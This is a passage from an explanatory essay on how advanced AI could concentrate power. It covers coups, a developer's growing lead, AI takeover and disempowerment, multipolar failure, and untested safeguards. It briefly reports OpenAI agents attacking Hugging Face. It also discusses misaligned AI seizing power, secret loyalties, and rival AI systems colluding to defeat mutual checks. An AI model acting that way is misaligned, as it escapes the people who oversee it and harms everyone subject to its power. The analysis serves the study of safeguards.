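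This argument has no past case to draw on, and coups are extremely rare in mature democracies. The argument also assumes that the plotters can rely on their AI, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that even a leading developer cannot count on full control. A plotter who worries about this might not try. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter who went ahead would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it, which would give a misaligned system an excellent chance to take power for itself.

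Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, thinks a small group could take control without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she imagined a United States that still holds elections. Parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates. The candidates compete to offer voters the largest payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. This would be mostly agenda control, because citizens would still choose between candidates but have little say in who or what was on offer.

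### How long a lead would have to last

Many of these arguments depend on one group having much better AI than everyone else. 80,000 Hours suggests that the first developer to automate AI research might keep increasing its lead, because its AI would build even better AI. The developer, or its country, might then outgrow the rest of the world without fighting anyone.

Suppose a company starts with 1 percent of world output and grows by 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It would have about half of the world's output after 20 years and 99 percent after 40. But if its rivals caught up with its growth rate after five years, it would have only about 3 percent. A company would therefore need a long lead to outgrow the rest of the world, though a short one might be enough for a coup.

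Some evidence suggests that AI research is becoming automated. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that any company is pulling ahead of its rivals, because those rivals may be automating their research too.

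Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far ahead a leader can get. On Artificial Analysis's widely used index, the leading model in late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so outsiders have capable models, though weaker than the leader's. The index doesn't measure how much practical power that gap represents, and it covers only what companies release. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. Such limits may prevent misuse, but they also widen the gap between those with access and everyone else.

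A downloaded model is also of limited use without computers to run it on. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of the hardware comes from a few suppliers. Few other organisations could run millions of AI workers. Computing power is therefore concentrated, but among several rivals that may be able to check one another. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) says AI could radically concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but he treats this as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very harmful. He also thinks AI could bring great abundance and freedom.

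### When AI systems are the powerful members

In a coup, AI serves the goals of the people who control it. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers AI systems that hold power themselves and have no concern for human flourishing. The usual reason to expect this is that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so many goal-driven systems may seek them. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that they succeed, although his own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably. He then asks what people would lose, and distinguishes three possibilities:

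- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer get what they need to build a good life, such as food, shelter and friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

If the automatic controller on the dam had goals of its own, it could dominate the farmers by forcing them to grow crops they didn't want, or incapacitate them by leaving them too little water to live on. It could also disenfranchise them by making every important decision about the valley's future, even if they lived comfortably.

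More AI power doesn't automatically mean less human power. AI systems could become more capable without taking anything from people, just as a new dam can help all five farms. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

The same safeguard can have opposite effects depending on whether people or AI systems hold the power. Perfectly obedient AI could not take power for itself, but it would be ideal for a dictator. AI that can refuse its operator might stop a coup, but people would have to trust its judgment about when to refuse.

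### Competition that serves nobody

Critch, who also studied the machine that serves two owners, doubts that the results of a multi-agent system have to serve anyone. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person or AI system causing it. A robust agent-agnostic process continues much as before if different agents take over its parts. Critch's examples include wars and economies.

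In one story, companies automate their management because automated companies negotiate and produce faster. These companies increasingly trade with one another and need less from anyone else. Their boards let the machines decide more quickly because a slower company would lose business. Over time, the boards lose track of whether the companies still serve people. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

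Critics reply that the story depends on AI systems failing to serve their owners. A company with a loyal automated manager could compete just as hard and still pay its profits to its shareholders, who would use some of the money to protect their food and water. The disagreement is partly about how much serving people slows a company's growth. Suppose every company earns 10 percent a year on its capital. A company that pays out a tenth of its profit grows by 9 percent a year, while one that reinvests everything grows by 10 percent. If they start equal, the first is still 63 percent as large as the second after 50 years. But if consulting people slowed the first company's growth to 5 percent, it would be only about a tenth as large.

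Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worries about the early years, when speed matters most and companies with no aim except growth might win. He thinks the companies' boards would all prefer to slow down but would fail to agree to do so.

If he is right, the system moves away from the goals of its strong members as well as its weak ones. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, rather than drift, because everyone could do better. The distinction affects what might help, because the companies' owners would gain from an agreement to slow down, whereas Farm A would lose from an agreement that gave its neighbours more say over the water.

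### The case for a central authority

If competition is the danger, concentrating power might reduce it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people with no common power over them live in constant danger from one another. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but it also sets out how concentration could reduce the risks from advanced AI. A single developer would have no rivals pushing it to neglect safety. One dominant country would have nobody to fight a great-power war with. Fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons if only one actor had the most dangerous systems.

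Suppose competition between AI developers carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and otherwise gives each small farm 50 units. Each farm can then expect an average of 0.9 × 50 = 45 units. A central authority would reduce the chance of disaster to 2 percent but would decide what each farm gets. A farm would do better under the authority only if it received more than 45/0.98, or about 46 units. If competition carried a 50 percent chance of disaster, 26 units would be enough. The case for a central authority therefore depends on how dangerous competition is and how much the authority would leave for others, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

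80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and safety research could reduce the same dangers without a single ruler. The struggle to become that ruler might also cause the reckless competition that concentrating power is supposed to prevent. Rivals can sometimes agree to restrain themselves, though such agreements may not last. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate its pace and committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

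### From concentration to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts one of these outcomes also has to explain how the powerful would do harm and why courts, elections, rivals and other means of correction would fail. Showing that people have delegated decisions to AI is not enough, since they may be able to take those decisions back. The paper adds that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe.

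The same reasoning applies to drift. A June release of 44 percent instead of 68 percent is unfair to the small farms by one standard, but they can survive it and may reverse it later. A forecast of permanent disempowerment needs separate evidence that they could never reverse their loss of power.

80,000 Hours offers three reasons why AI might make concentrated power harder to reverse. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. AI could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. A single world power would also have no foreign enemies. Hadshar notes that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and that competition with rivals contributed to the fall of the Soviet Union. On this account, permanent dominance is much more plausible with one global power than with several, so evidence that one company or government is becoming dominant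 would not be enough to show that its dominance would be permanent.

### Safeguards that nobody has tested

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep AI from removing the old checks. Each targets one of the premises of the argument for drift:

| Safeguard | Premise it attacks | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties must approve important actions | Power is unequal | One person controls all the approvers |
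| AI obeys the law before its operator | The powerful can use their power for their own goals | The operator changes the law or retrains the AI |
| Auditors look for secret loyalties | Power is unequal, without others knowing | The loyalty is too well hidden |
| Rival AI systems check one another | Nothing offsets the use of power | The systems collude or share a flaw |

Requiring several approvals restores some of the protection that large numbers of people provided. If three officials each had a 20 percent chance of approving an illegal order, and decided independently, the chance that all three would approve it would be less than 1 percent. If the president could appoint and dismiss them at will, that chance might be close to the chance that a single loyal official would approve it.

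An AI that puts the law first would refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers do. It could be more reliable than soldiers, who may obey out of fear or to win a promotion. But soldiers can each decide for themselves, whereas copies of one model will probably all obey or all refuse, so anyone who can retrain the model can remove the whole check at once. This safeguard also protects people only as well as the law does.

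Audits matter most when a developer's systems are already inside a government or an army. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders might be unable to find a secret loyalty if the developer has much better AI than they do. Hadshar suggests that a well-meaning company might hide a way to switch off its systems in case a government used them to seize power, and that removing it in an audit would also remove a check on the government. Government oversight involves a similar trade-off, because it limits AI companies but gives officials more power.

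Rival systems can check one another only if they are independent. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several providers, so that one company's loyalty or mistake doesn't affect them all. But models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. A coalition of rivals also faces the difficulty Hendrycks describes if one system becomes stronger than the rest combined.

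None of these safeguards brings the goals of the powerful closer to those of everyone else, and nobody has tested any of them against a real attempt to seize power with AI. Researchers could start by testing them in games like Borah's, where a fixed limit on withdrawals protected the shared pool. They could require two peasants to approve any large withdrawal by the king, or let the king act only through an assistant that refuses to break the rules. They could then give the king a way to bribe the peasants or replace the assistant, and see whether the safeguards still protect the pool.
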